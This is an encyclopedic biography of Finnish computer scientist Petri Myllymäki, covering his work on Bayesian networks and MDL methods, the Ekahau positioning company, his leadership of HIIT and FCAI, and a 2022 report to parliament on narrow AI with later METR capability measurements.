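# Petri Myllymäki, Finnish AI researcher and adviser on AI governance

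## Education and research on probabilistic models, from 1987

Petri Myllymäki (born 1962) is a Finnish computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the University of Helsinki. Most of his research is on probabilistic models, which assign a probability to each possible set of observations. He later became director of the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT) and vice-director of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). In 2023 and 2024 he sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI.

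Myllymäki became a research assistant at the University of Helsinki in October 1987, the first appointment listed in his *Curriculum Vitae*. He took his master's degree there in 1991, a licentiate (a Finnish degree between the master's and the doctorate) in 1994 and his doctorate in 1995. From March to August 1995 he was an academic visitor at the University of London. He then held several fixed-term posts, some of them overlapping, at the University of Helsinki and the Academy of Finland, the state research funder. In 1999 he became a docent, a Finnish qualification to teach at university level, and from August 1999 to July 2003 he was an Academy Research Fellow. He later became a professor in Helsinki.

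### Bayesian networks and the doctoral thesis

His early work centered on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a probabilistic model drawn as a graph without cycles, in which each variable depends directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. For example, a network might have three yes-or-no variables: whether a patient has flu, whether she has a fever, and whether a flu test comes back positive. One arrow runs from flu to fever and another from flu to the test. There is no arrow between fever and the test because we assume that, once we know whether the patient has flu, knowing whether she has a fever doesn't help us predict the test result.

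The probability of any combination is then P(flu) × P(fever | flu) × P(test | flu), where the bar means "given". Suppose 10% of patients have flu, fever occurs in 80% of those with flu and 10% of the rest, and the test is positive for 90% of those with flu and 5% of the rest. Flu, fever and a positive test occur together with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. Fever and a positive test occur without flu with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0045. So a feverish patient with a positive test has flu with probability 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.0045), or about 94%.

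Five numbers specify this model, while a full table of the eight combinations would need seven. The difference is small here but grows quickly as variables are added. Twenty yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each need at most 80 numbers, while the full table would need more than a million.

Myllymäki's doctoral thesis, *Mapping Bayesian networks to stochastic neural networks* (1995), is about finding the most probable combination of values for the unknown variables in a network when the others (the symptoms, say) are fixed. This is hard in a large network, because 30 unknown yes-or-no variables have about a billion possible combinations. A standard method of the time was simulated annealing with Gibbs sampling. The computer redraws one variable at a time at random, given the current values of the others, and gradually reduces the randomness until the values settle.

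Myllymäki translated the Bayesian network into a stochastic neural network, whose simple units switch on and off with probabilities that depend on the weighted connections between them. He proved that the updating process converges to a state that gives a most probable combination of values. All the variables can change at the same time, so many processors can share the work. In his simulations, this parallel annealing outperformed annealing that updates one variable at a time, "provided that suitable hardware is available", which was a demanding condition in 1995.

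The connection weights in this scheme come from the Bayesian network, and so from a human expert's knowledge of the domain. In the thesis abstract, Myllymäki presented this as an advantage because it avoids a learning process he called time-consuming and unreliable. He saw medical diagnosis, pattern recognition and design problems as possible uses.

The thesis grew out of several years of work at the department. The University of Helsinki (1994) traced its neural computing research to the NEULOG project, which ran from 1988 to 1991. The project produced a prototype language for stating probabilistic knowledge and a compiler that turned the statements into stochastic neural networks. Myllymäki's licentiate thesis, *Bayesian Reasoning by Stochastic Neural Networks*, summarized much of this work.

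### The Complex Systems Computation Group

In 1994 the department's neural computing group consisted of Patrik Floréen, Kari Laasonen, Myllymäki, Pekka Orponen and Henry Tirri. By 1996 Orponen, Myllymäki and Tirri belonged to the Complex Systems Computation Group (CoSCo), along with the younger researchers Tomi Silander, Petri Kontkanen and Jussi Lahtinen. Myllymäki co-founded CoSCo and later led it, according to a 2017 biography from NordForsk, the Nordic research funding body. His most frequent co-author in these years was Tirri, who became Nokia's chief technology officer in 2011.

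The group defined a complex system as a collection of simple interacting parts whose joint behavior produces large-scale phenomena. The University of Helsinki's *Neural computing and complex systems (CoSCo)* describes a wide research program covering neural networks, statistical models, genetic algorithms, and case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution of a similar old one. The university reported that by 1998 the group had concentrated on Bayesian networks and related models. The Academy of Finland, the technology agency TEKES, and companies including Nokia, Kone and ABB funded the group.

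The group also put its methods on the web for others to use. Its B-Course server, which analyzed data that users sent in, had thousands of users worldwide by 2007, according to the University of Helsinki's *Complex Systems Computation Research Group* (2007). Researchers had applied it to HIV vaccine development, gene data and birdsong.

### Finding the best network

The thesis took the Bayesian network as given, but often nobody knows where the arrows should go, and they have to be learned from data. In 2006 Silander and Myllymäki published *A Simple Approach for Finding the Globally Optimal Bayesian Network Structure*, which describes an algorithm that takes a complete table of data and returns a network with the highest possible score. The score measures how well a network accounts for the data, usually with a penalty for complexity. The algorithm works with any score that is a sum of local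 scores, one for each variable and its parents, and several popular scores have that form.

Three variables allow 25 different networks, so one could try them all, but ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. There are far fewer local scores. Each of the ten variables can have any subset of the other nine as its parents, which makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 scores. The first step computes all of these scores and is the only step that uses the data.

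Giving each variable its best-scoring parents may create a cycle, with flu as a parent of fever and fever as a parent of flu. A Bayesian network cannot contain cycles, so the remaining steps prevent them.

The second step finds the best parents for each variable within every set of candidate parents. These are either the whole set or the best parents within a subset that has one fewer candidate. If the computer works from small sets to large ones, it has already stored the answers for the smaller sets.

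The third step relies on a fact about graphs without cycles: at least one variable has no arrows leaving it. (Follow the arrows from anywhere. The path can never return to a variable it has passed, so it has to end.) Suppose that in the best network for flu, fever and test, the test is such a last variable. Then the test must have its best parents from among flu and fever, and the rest must be the best network for flu and fever alone, because a better one would improve the whole. So for every subset W of the variables, the algorithm tries each member s in last place and keeps the one with the highest total:

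best(W) = max over s in W of [ best local score of s, with parents from W without s + best(W without s) ]

Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one. The computer again starts with the smallest, so it has always computed both terms on the right before it needs them.

The fourth step builds the ordering from the end, taking the last variable of the full set, then the last of those that remain, and so on. The fifth step uses the results of the second to give each variable its best parents from among the variables before it. All arrows then point forward along the ordering, so the network cannot contain a cycle.

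Silander and Myllymäki demonstrated the method on 29 variables that described 194 nations and their flags. This required about 7.8 billion local scores, which four dual-processor computers calculated in a little over six hours. The whole job took about 10 hours. They also spent two hours running a greedy search, a common shortcut that keeps making small improvements to a network. The best network it found scored 33.7 points below the optimum on a logarithmic scale. If all networks are equally probable beforehand, the optimal network is about 400 trillion times as probable, given the data, as the one the greedy search found.

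Earlier researchers had put the limit for a rival exact method at 25 variables. Silander and Myllymäki put theirs at 32, which is enough for many practical data sets. At that size the algorithm needs over 16 gigabytes of memory and about 800 gigabytes of disk, and each further variable doubles the memory. Learning the best network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows, so the gain was limited to a few variables.

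"Best" here means best by the chosen score, which turned out to be a weak point. One popular score has a setting, the equivalent sample size, that controls how much weight prior assumptions get. Silander and Myllymäki varied it from extremely small to very large values on a yeast data set with nine variables, and could get an "optimal" network with any number of arrows. Silander (2009), in *The Most Probable Bayesian Network and Beyond*, used the algorithm to study this sensitivity further and called it severe. It is hard to see how anyone could have established this without an exact method, since with a greedy search one can't tell whether the score or the search caused the result.

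### A faster way to compute the NML penalty

Meanwhile, CoSCo was working on a criterion that needs no prior assumptions. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen had developed the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which is to choose the model that allows the shortest total description of the data. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible, so a model that compresses the data well has captured some of its regularities. The difficulty is penalizing flexible models fairly, because a model with enough freedom can fit anything.

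Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) is a form of MDL that divides the best-fit probability of the data by the sum of the best-fit probabilities of all possible data sets of the same size. For example, with two observations in two categories, A and B, the possible data sets are AA, AB, BA and BB. The model that fits AA best gives A a probability of 1, so it gives the data a probability of 1. The same holds for BB. For AB and BA, the best-fitting model gives each category a probability of 1/2, so it gives the data a probability of 1/4. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, and the NML probability of AA is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

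With a third category, C, three data sets have a best-fit probability of 1 and six have 1/4, so the sum is 4.5 and the NML probability of AA falls to 0.22. The description length of AA rises from 1.32 bits with two categories to 2.17 with three, because the extra category increases the sum without improving the fit to AA.

With K categories and n observations the sum runs over Kⁿ data sets. For 10 categories and 100 observations that is 10¹⁰⁰ terms, which no computer will ever add up one by one. Kontkanen (2009), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for MDL-Optimal Density Estimation and Data Clustering*, a thesis he wrote with Myllymäki as his advisor, recounts how the group brought the cost down. In 2003 it had a method whose running time grew with the square of n, which Kontkanen credits to their co-author Wray Buntine. In 2005 Kontkanen and Myllymäki found a faster one, but it was prone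 to serious rounding errors. Their 2007 paper gave a simple recurrence for the sum, here written C(K, n):

C(K+2, n) = C(K+1, n) + (n/K) · C(K, n)

For n = 2, the starting values are C(1, 2) = 1, since a single category allows only one possible data set, and C(2, 2) = 2.5 from the count above. With K = 1 the formula gives C(3, 2) = 2.5 + (2/1) × 1 = 4.5, the same as the direct count. The next step gives C(4, 2) = 4.5 + (2/2) × 2.5 = 7. For larger n, only C(2, n) takes much computation, as it is a sum of n + 1 terms. Each further category then takes one multiplication and one addition, and the rounding problem no longer arises.

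The shortcut matters because choosing between models means computing the penalty many times. Using MDL to choose the number of bars in a histogram, for example, requires the penalty for each candidate number, and the recurrence yields all of them in a single pass. Kontkanen and Myllymäki used it in another 2007 paper to find the optimal number of bars and the optimal borders between them. The group also applied NML to clustering, where the number of clusters is unknown, an idea Kontkanen credits to Myllymäki.

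Before exact values were available, people relied on approximations. Kontkanen checked these against the exact values and found that the simplest and best known, the Bayesian information criterion, lost accuracy rapidly as the number of categories rose. With more than three categories, it tended to set the penalty too high, which favors models that are too simple.

The recurrence covers a single variable, and the full NML sum for Bayesian networks still took too much computation. *Bayesian Network Structure Learning using Factorized NML Universal Models*, a 2008 paper by Roos, Silander and colleagues including Kontkanen and Myllymäki, proposed a variant that required less. A year later, Kontkanen wrote that the first results suggested that it could be useful.

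### Locating people by wireless signals, and Ekahau

The application with the longest commercial life was indoor positioning. A laptop in an office receives signals from several wireless access points, and the strength of each signal depends on where the laptop is. The traditional approach converts signals into distances and angles and then applies geometry, which works poorly when errors make the measurements contradict each other. In *A Probabilistic Approach to WLAN User Location Estimation*, Roos, Myllymäki and colleagues (2002) treated the task as learning from examples instead of modelling the physics. They measured signal strengths at known places and estimated how probable each strength was at each place. They then used Bayes' rule to turn a new measurement into a probability for every location, with the same arithmetic as in the flu example.

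The test site was one floor of an office, 16 by 40 meters, with 10 access points. The researchers carried a laptop around a two-meter grid and recorded 20 measurements at each of 155 points, then repeated this five days later. For the test, they took 20 measurements at each of 120 other points, as far from the calibration points as the grid allowed. They compared two probabilistic methods, which differ in how they estimate the signal distributions, with a nearest neighbor rule that returns the place whose recorded signals are most similar to the new ones.

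| Method | Average error, 1 measurement | Average error, 20 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 3.71 m | 1.67 m |
| Kernel (probabilistic) | 2.57 m | 1.69 m |
| Histogram (probabilistic) | 2.76 m | 1.56 m |

The probabilistic methods helped most when there were few measurements. With only one, as for someone walking quickly, they cut the average error by about a meter. With 20 measurements at one spot, all three methods were nearly equally accurate. The histogram method's average error stayed below two meters even with one calibration point per 25 square meters, about a fifth of the original density.

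This was one floor of one building, and the team collected the test data on the same day and with the same laptop as the second round of calibration. Roos and colleagues acknowledged that conditions change over time and that a real system would need recalibration now and then. A harder trial in Manhattan in 2002 simulated emergency calls, with at most 60 seconds of signal and no model of the building interiors. Slides by Myllymäki and Tirri (2003) give an error of at most 27 meters in 67% of cases and at most 85 meters in 95%.

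Two of the office study's five authors worked for Ekahau, a company started in Helsinki in 2000 based on the group's research. Pekkala (2018), in *Finnish Machine Learning Research Behind Acclaimed Acquisition Deal*, names nine CoSCo researchers behind the technology, including Myllymäki, Tirri, Roos, Silander and Kontkanen. The same nine are the inventors on a US patent that belonged to Ekahau, *Location estimation in wireless telecommunication networks* (Kontkanen, Lahtinen and colleagues, 2007). The company moved its headquarters to the United States in 2003 to be near its customers and investors, according to RFID Journal's *WiFi Coverage Helps Ekahau Find RTLS Opportunity*, and sold tags that customers could track over ordinary Wi-Fi.

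Ekahau was known for its tools for designing and troubleshooting wireless networks by 2018, when the network-testing company Ookla bought it. The price was not public, but the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* estimated it at 100 to 130 million euros. Myllymäki told Pekkala that the process had been too long and indirect for the sale to make the original innovators rich. He still considered it a success for Finnish science and pointed out that most of the 75 employees worked in Finland. The University of Helsinki also lists him as a co-founder of BayesIT, Cloud'N'Sci, Etsimo, Sightful and Sprint.ai.

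### The move to deep neural networks

In 1998 CoSCo reported that its Bayesian decision software, D-SIDE, consistently beat neural networks and decision trees on public classification data. That ranking did not last. Tampere University's *The First Wave of Artificial Intelligence in Finland* describes how neural networks gained more layers and grew from thousands of neurons to millions. From about 2012 these deep networks became the dominant method in image and speech recognition, and later in language processing. They learn their weights from very large amounts of data, using methods descended from the process that Myllymäki's thesis had tried to avoid.

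Work on Bayesian networks continued on a smaller scale. *Impact of Learning Strategies on the Quality of Bayesian Networks*, a 2015 study that Myllymäki co-wrote, compared exact methods with faster ones that offer weaker guarantees. The faster methods did well on artificial data but poorly on more realistic data. Networks found by exact search consistently predicted unseen data well.

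## Directing HIIT and helping to lead the Finnish Center for AI

While CoSCo was still producing its main results, Myllymäki began running research institutes. He did most of this work at the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), a joint institute of the University of Helsinki and Aalto University. The University of Helsinki and the Helsinki University of Technology, which became part of Aalto in 2010, founded HIIT in 1999. According to HIIT's *Highlights*, the purpose was to improve the quality, visibility and impact of Finnish research on information technology.

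### HIIT and Data to Intelligence

HIIT supports researchers in three university departments, two at Aalto and one at the University of Helsinki, with funding and joint events. A board of eight decides its overall strategy. According to HIIT's *About* page, each university appoints two academics to the board, they jointly appoint three people from outside, and HIIT's staff elect one member.

Myllymäki's CV dates his time on this board to 2002–2006. He was then a program director at HIIT until 2015.

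During those years he was also academic coordinator of Data to Intelligence (2012–2016), a public-private program on using large collections of data. It had a budget of over 40 million euros and brought together 50 companies and 20 research organizations. He had already worked with companies through CoSCo and Ekahau, but on a much smaller scale.

On August 1, 2016, he became director of HIIT. He succeeded Samuel Kaski, a professor at Aalto who had just won a five-year research professorship from the Academy of Finland. According to *Director of Helsinki Institute for Information Technology HIIT*, the University of Helsinki's advertisement for Myllymäki's successor, the director draws up the institute's strategy, is responsible for its budget, prepares the board's agenda, leads hiring, and deals with funders and companies. The director must also keep doing research and teach doctoral students.

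According to the advertisement, HIIT had about 300 researchers and a budget of around 19 million euros a year. Researchers had to compete for more than 85% of that money, or about 16 million euros a year, which helps explain why dealing with funders is part of the job. Myllymäki also directed the Helsinki Doctoral Education Network in ICT, according to the University of Helsinki.

He said he wanted HIIT to create a "Helsinki ICT" brand that would be among the most important in Europe. In Aalto University's *Petri Myllymäki new HIIT director*, he argued that the best researchers from both universities could solve large problems in digitalization if they worked together.

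It is hard to tell how far he succeeded. HIIT reports that Aalto routinely ranks among Europe's top ten universities in computer science and related engineering, while the University of Helsinki ranks between 130th and 300th in the world, depending on the ranking. But those rankings depend on much besides HIIT, and on work from before 2016. HIIT also reports that its scientific advisory board, a group of foreign researchers who last met in June 2025, judged the research excellent. That is more direct evidence about the institute, though HIIT's own board chooses the reviewers.

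### How FCAI began and who pays for it

The two universities behind HIIT also launched the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a national research center. VTT, the state-owned technical research center, joined as a third founding member in 2018. FCAI expected VTT to bring industry contacts and experience in applying technology.

FCAI followed from the Finnish government's first AI strategy. According to FCAI, its leaders and other researchers had contributed to that strategy, and Myllymäki's university profile lists him as a member of one of the working groups in the national strategy initiative. The strategy's support for such a center was therefore not independent of the people who came to run it, though this would have been hard to avoid in a country with few AI professors.

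The Academy of Finland then chose FCAI as one of its flagships, a small group of high-quality research clusters with a large effect on society. The first grant was a little over 8 million euros for four years from January 2019. For the second term, which lasts until the end of 2026, FCAI announced up to about 11 million euros more. The Academy confirmed half at once and deferred the other half to early 2025.

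FCAI's planned budget for the eight years was much larger, at about 250 million euros. The two flagship grants together were about 8% of that, and roughly half of what Data to Intelligence had spent in five years. In 2019–20 the flagship money was only about 3% of FCAI's funding, according to FCAI, and the rest came through many separate research projects. Any AI researcher at the three founding organizations can take part in FCAI, so the 250 million covers the work of a whole research community more than the spending of one office. The directors have most control over the flagship money, and over 90% of it goes to hiring new researchers.

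Kaski has been FCAI's director throughout, with Myllymäki as vice-director. HIIT's board now also acts as FCAI's board.

### What the vice-director does

FCAI divided responsibility for its work with partners among three people. Kaski coordinated fundamental research, Tua Huomo of VTT coordinated applied research, and Myllymäki coordinated what FCAI calls "AI across fields", meaning the use of AI in other sciences and parts of society.

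One result was AIX Forum, a series of events that FCAI started in autumn 2019. The X stands for any field where AI might help. At a typical event, experts from a field briefly presented problems they could not solve, and AI researchers then discussed possible solutions with them in a panel. Myllymäki said the first events covered traffic, public services, cancer research, economics, health and shipping.

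In one such collaboration the same year, researchers from FCAI, the two universities and the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare trained a neural network to predict how often elderly people would visit a health center or hospital. HIIT reported that its predictions were more accurate than those of the regression models usually used for this. Pekka Marttinen of Aalto, one of the researchers, said they wanted to add some of the network's features to existing models, which could then help officials allocate money. They did not plan to put the network itself into service. There is no sign that Myllymäki worked on the project.

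### Why FCAI wants AI that needs less data

FCAI researches AI that assists people with decisions, design and modeling. Such a system should be trustworthy and work with little data. It needs a model of its user as well as of the world, because it cannot help usefully without some estimate of what the person is trying to do.

Many of these tasks offer few data to learn from. An assistant that helps an engineer design a machine part may have to infer her preferences from a few dozen choices. A hospital may have treated only a hundred patients with a rare disease. A system that needs millions of examples is no use in either case. One remedy is to build existing knowledge into the model, as when a doctor supplies the probabilities in a Bayesian network for diagnosing flu, and then to adjust it with whatever observations there are. Probabilistic modeling is one of FCAI's two main strengths in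 machine learning, along with deep learning, according to the Research Council of Finland's *FCAI*. (The Research Council is the Academy of Finland under its newer English name.)

Training on less data may also save energy, because it usually takes less computing, but FCAI does not include this benefit in its summary of the research agenda. Some methods need a lot of computing even when there is little data. For example, Silander and Myllymäki's exact search for the best Bayesian network took hours of computing on a small table of data.

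Myllymäki also saw a strategic reason for this agenda. When FCAI became a flagship, many people believed Europe had already lost the AI race to the United States and China. He replied that "the game is only just beginning", because existing methods worked well on certain problems but left many others unsolved. He told FCAI that Europe's best prospects were in understandable and trustworthy AI that makes effective use of data.

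Part of this argument is now out of date. Companies train large language models once on enormous amounts of text, and the models can then do many new tasks with few or no examples. This also helps when data is scarce, and it favors whoever can afford the initial training. The argument is stronger for hospital records, factory measurements and other data that the large models were not trained on, and for decisions that someone must be able to explain.

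In its second term, FCAI added a focus on virtual laboratories, which are computer environments where researchers in other fields can work with the help of AI tools.

### ELLIS

Worry about American and Chinese competition also led to the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine learning researchers that began in 2018. Its founders wanted to keep European research at the highest level and give good researchers a reason to stay in Europe. ELLIS works through local units, which arrange visits and events and fund doctoral students. Helsinki was among the first 17 cities to get a unit, which FCAI hosts.

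Myllymäki is an ELLIS Fellow at the Helsinki unit and has chaired the ELLIS coordination committee. His University of Helsinki staff homepage, *Petri Myllymäki, Ph.D., Docent of Computer Science*, also lists him as Director of External Relations and a member of the network's Executive Committee.

Finland later gained a full ELLIS research institute. The entrepreneur Peter Sarlin donated money for it and for new AI professorships at 13 Finnish universities. In the University of Helsinki's *Peter Sarlin makes substantial donation to strengthen AI research in Finland*, Myllymäki called Finland one of Europe's leading AI countries and attributed this to decades of work on methods.

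His example was Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. Linnainmaa found an efficient way to calculate how much each step of a long computation affects the final result. Neural networks learn by using the same kind of calculation to determine how much each connection weight contributed to an error. The background document for the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics cited his work in connection with that of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the winners. The thesis is good evidence that the Finnish tradition is old, but it cannot show where Finland stands today.

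ELLIS Institute Finland officially opened in November 2025, with Kaski as its director. FCAI (2025) reported that the institute recruited ten principal investigators in its first year. It is on Aalto's campus in Otaniemi.

### Advice to the Finnish state

Myllymäki's work for the government began around the time FCAI was taking shape. According to his CV, he belonged to a working group on digitalization and AI at the Ministry of Education and Culture in 2018. It is not clear what the group recommended.

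Sirpa Paatero, then minister of local government, later set up an expert group to advise on AI and digitalization across the government. She made Myllymäki a permanent member and appointed several others from FCAI, according to FCAI's *Three-year project on testing of machine learning systems launched*.

He also sat on the steering group that oversaw AuroraAI, a program the Ministry of Finance ran from 2020 to 2022. Finnish public services are split among many agencies and municipalities, and people often need several at once, for example when they lose a job or move away to study. AuroraAI was meant to connect these services, along with some from companies and charities, so that software could suggest suitable ones.

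In the same period, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment ran "AI 4.0", a program to promote AI and other digital technology in Finnish companies, especially small and medium-sized ones. Myllymäki was in its EU group. There is no public record of what he personally argued for in any of these groups, so their recommendations cannot be taken as his own views.

Myllymäki has served on the board of CSC, the national computing center, since 2021, according to CSC's *Petri Myllymäki*. The company belongs to the Finnish state and higher education institutions. It provides researchers with supercomputers and cloud computing, and hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer that began operating in 2021. Unlike an advisory group, which can only make recommendations, CSC's board is responsible for how the company is run. Researchers at HIIT and FCAI use CSC's machines, so Myllymäki also knows the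 company from its customers' side.

CSC also lists him as a member of the Finnish Committee for Research Data and of the national expert group for Cluster 4 of Horizon Europe, the part of the EU's research program that covers digital technology, industry and space. He has been on the board of ADRA, an association that works with the European Commission on AI, data and robotics.

### His posts in December 2026

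Juho Rousu, a professor of computer science at Aalto, succeeded Myllymäki as director of HIIT on January 1, 2026. Rousu had been vice-director from 2016 to 2018 and again from 2022, mostly under Myllymäki. The universities had first advertised the job with a starting date of August 1, 2025. HIIT announced that Rousu's term ends on July 31, 2030, exactly five years after that date, so apparently only the start was delayed. Myllymäki's CV gives only the year 2025 for the end of his term, but it seems most likely that he handed over at the turn of the year. He is not in HIIT's present steering group or on the board that took office in April 2026.

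His homepage and CSC biography still list him under the outdated title of director, as did Aalto University's research portal in March 2026. That same month, the University of Helsinki's *Petri Myllymäki* listed him as a professor of computer science affiliated with HIIT and FCAI, without a director's title. The outdated title makes the homepage and CSC biography weak evidence that he still holds the other posts they list, including those at ELLIS, ADRA and CSC.

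He still appears to be vice-director of FCAI. His CV dates that post from 2019 to 2026, and the University of Helsinki lists him as manager of two flagship grants that run until December 31, 2026. The university's *Researchers specialised in artificial intelligence, data science and algorithms*, updated in July 2026, has an entry for a vice-director that fits him. It describes the job as including national and international collaboration between fields of science and sectors of society.

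FCAI's flagship funding runs until the end of the year, but Finland will continue to have an AI flagship. In 2026 the Research Council of Finland chose six new flagships, on AI expertise, inequality, global health threats, emotions, a fair transition to hydrogen, and the combination of intelligence with data networks (Suomen Akatemia, 2026). The AI flagship, FCAI-X, will develop new AI methods. Aalto University coordinates it, according to the university's *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa*, from November 2026. It is not yet clear whether Myllymäki has a part in FCAI-X.

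## What he told the Finnish parliament about AI in 2022

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future commissioned the book *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future"; Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022). Myllymäki wrote its seven-page opening chapter, "Mitä tekoäly on?" ("What is AI?"), with Heikki Ailisto, a VTT research professor who was in charge of industry and society at FCAI.

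The committee had discussed AI regularly since 2018. In 2021, experts told it that systems built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, might soon hold millions of conversations on social media at once, with people who could hardly tell they were talking to a machine. So the committee tried the model out. The futurologist Risto Linturi set up two "AI personas" by describing them to the model in ordinary language, one as an expert on sustainable development and the other as an entrepreneur excited about technology. Members of parliament sent them written questions in a remote meeting, and the personas gave very different answers from the same source material.

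After this, the committee wanted a broad, readable overview for politicians and citizens. It also asked the authors for permission to use their texts as expert opinions on five government papers about EU policy. But the committee drew on many experts, so nobody can trace a particular conclusion to this chapter.

Ailisto and Myllymäki consulted their online sources in September and October 2021, which dates the chapter to that autumn, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both men signed the whole chapter rather than separate parts, so its claims are joint. At least one claim, that Finland and Europe are well placed but the race has only begun, is close to what Myllymäki told FCAI on his own.

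### Narrow AI and strong AI

Ailisto and Myllymäki wrote that researchers have no agreed definition of AI because nobody has defined natural intelligence either. They concentrated on machine learning, which they described as an artificial system that observes its environment and adjusts its operation in response. They said that such a system learns only "in some sense", since the process has little in common with how people learn.

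In ordinary programming, a person works out in detail how the program should react to each situation. In machine learning, the programmer supplies a framework and a mechanism, and the program then adjusts itself to the data within narrow limits. The chapter's example is a neural network that identifies dog breeds. An algorithm gradually changes the network's coefficients until the network gives the right breeds for the training photographs. The network can then recognize a Finnish Spitz in a photograph it has never processed. It may be right 95% of the time, but its answer is never certain.

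Ailisto and Myllymäki thought this method could produce only very simple programs for narrow, well-defined tasks, such as forecasting Finland's electricity use for the coming week or finding a slight abnormality in an X-ray. A useful product also needs conventionally written modules to collect the data, act on the results and interact with the user. Because nobody writes the learned module by hand, people need a way to understand it and check that it works correctly and reliably.

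They contrasted this narrow AI with strong AI, or general, human-like intelligence. Strong AI was a long-term goal, and experts disagreed widely about when, or whether, anyone would reach it. They wrote that all existing systems were narrow and that new ones would be too, far into the future. They considered it very unlikely that a strong AI that could threaten people would come about by accident. They also wrote that current programs have no consciousness and no real understanding of the information they process.

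### The go player and the problems of larger networks

Their main example of narrowness was a program that plays the board game go. An amateur who follows its moves can beat the best professional. But the program cannot see the board or move the stones, and it does not know that it is playing a game, or even that people exist. Nobody can use it to play another game, let alone to drive a car.

This was accurate about trained programs, but less so about the methods used to train them. By 2018 the AI company DeepMind had used a single learning method, AlphaZero, to master go, chess and shogi, though it had to train a separate network for each game.

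In 2021, developers were already building networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ailisto and Myllymäki wrote that this growth would worsen three problems without directly leading to more general or stronger AI.

One was opacity. A network's output comes from the tiny effects of millions or billions of parameters, and usually no one can summarize in understandable terms how it reached a result, even though the mathematics of building it is quite simple. Another was the advantage of the technology giants. Larger networks can use more data, which favors companies that have collected enormous amounts, often by compromising privacy. The authors thought this could amount to a kind of monopoly. The last was the amount of computation and energy that training requires. They expected this to favor whoever could best turn data into money, for example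 through personalized advertising, and they called the worldwide energy use of machine learning close to alarming.

As a remedy, they proposed a new generation of systems that would need less data, computation and energy, a goal that is also a large part of FCAI's research agenda. These systems should combine different kinds of data and help people with a wide range of work, rather than only automate simple tasks one at a time.

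### Advice on the economy and the EU AI Act

In the chapter, Ailisto and Myllymäki were cautious about economic forecasts. In 2017 the consulting firm Accenture had predicted that AI could double annual growth in Finland and the United States, from 2% to 4%, until 2030. Over 13 years, that would make an economy about 67% larger instead of 29%. Another firm, McKinsey, had made a similar estimate for Finland. Ailisto and Myllymäki pointed out that neither the extra growth nor the mass unemployment that others feared had appeared. They thought the largest effects might come later than people had assumed, because existing methods were not good enough for every part of society.

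The caution was justified, because a forecast of 4% growth a year proved far too high. Finland's economy shrank in 2023 and barely grew in 2024. The war in Ukraine and higher interest rates were a large part of the reason, so those two years are weak evidence about what AI can do for growth.

They advised politicians to spend more on research, train and recruit specialists, and use AI deliberately in public services, from health care to defense. They thought it especially important to influence the EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. They wanted its rules to be clear and favorable to innovation. They said Europe should avoid even the impression of heavy and complicated procedures, because companies and public bodies might then decide not to use AI at all. They also said the use of AI had to be consistent with society's basic values and citizens' rights, and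 they wanted this to be a strong motive behind all European regulation of AI.

These aims can conflict. The chapter treats checking that a learned program is correct and reliable as a central problem, and a company that must prove this to a regulator needs tests, records and time. Ailisto and Myllymäki did not say how much of that burden would be excessive, or which uses of AI would justify it. Myllymäki returned to the subject of regulation in 2024.

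### Learned programs did not stay narrow

The claim that learned programs would stay narrow far into the future was wrong. A single general-purpose model can now write software, solve mathematical problems and answer questions about an X-ray.

The evaluation group METR measures part of this change with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported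 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Time horizons are relevant to generality because the same model attempts all the tasks. A long horizon alone does not make a model general, since a go program might also save a person many hours of thought. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed.

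There are good reasons not to treat these horizons as a measure of ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

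The trend is better supported than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long.

Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But this doesn't make them narrow in the chapter's sense, because they can attempt both tasks, which a go program can't.

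It is harder to say whether today's models count as strong AI. Ailisto and Myllymäki divided AI into systems for one limited task and systems with human-like intelligence, and a model that does many kinds of work but isn't much like a person fits neither description. Test scores also don't settle whether a model is conscious or really understands anything.

### What they meant by "directly"

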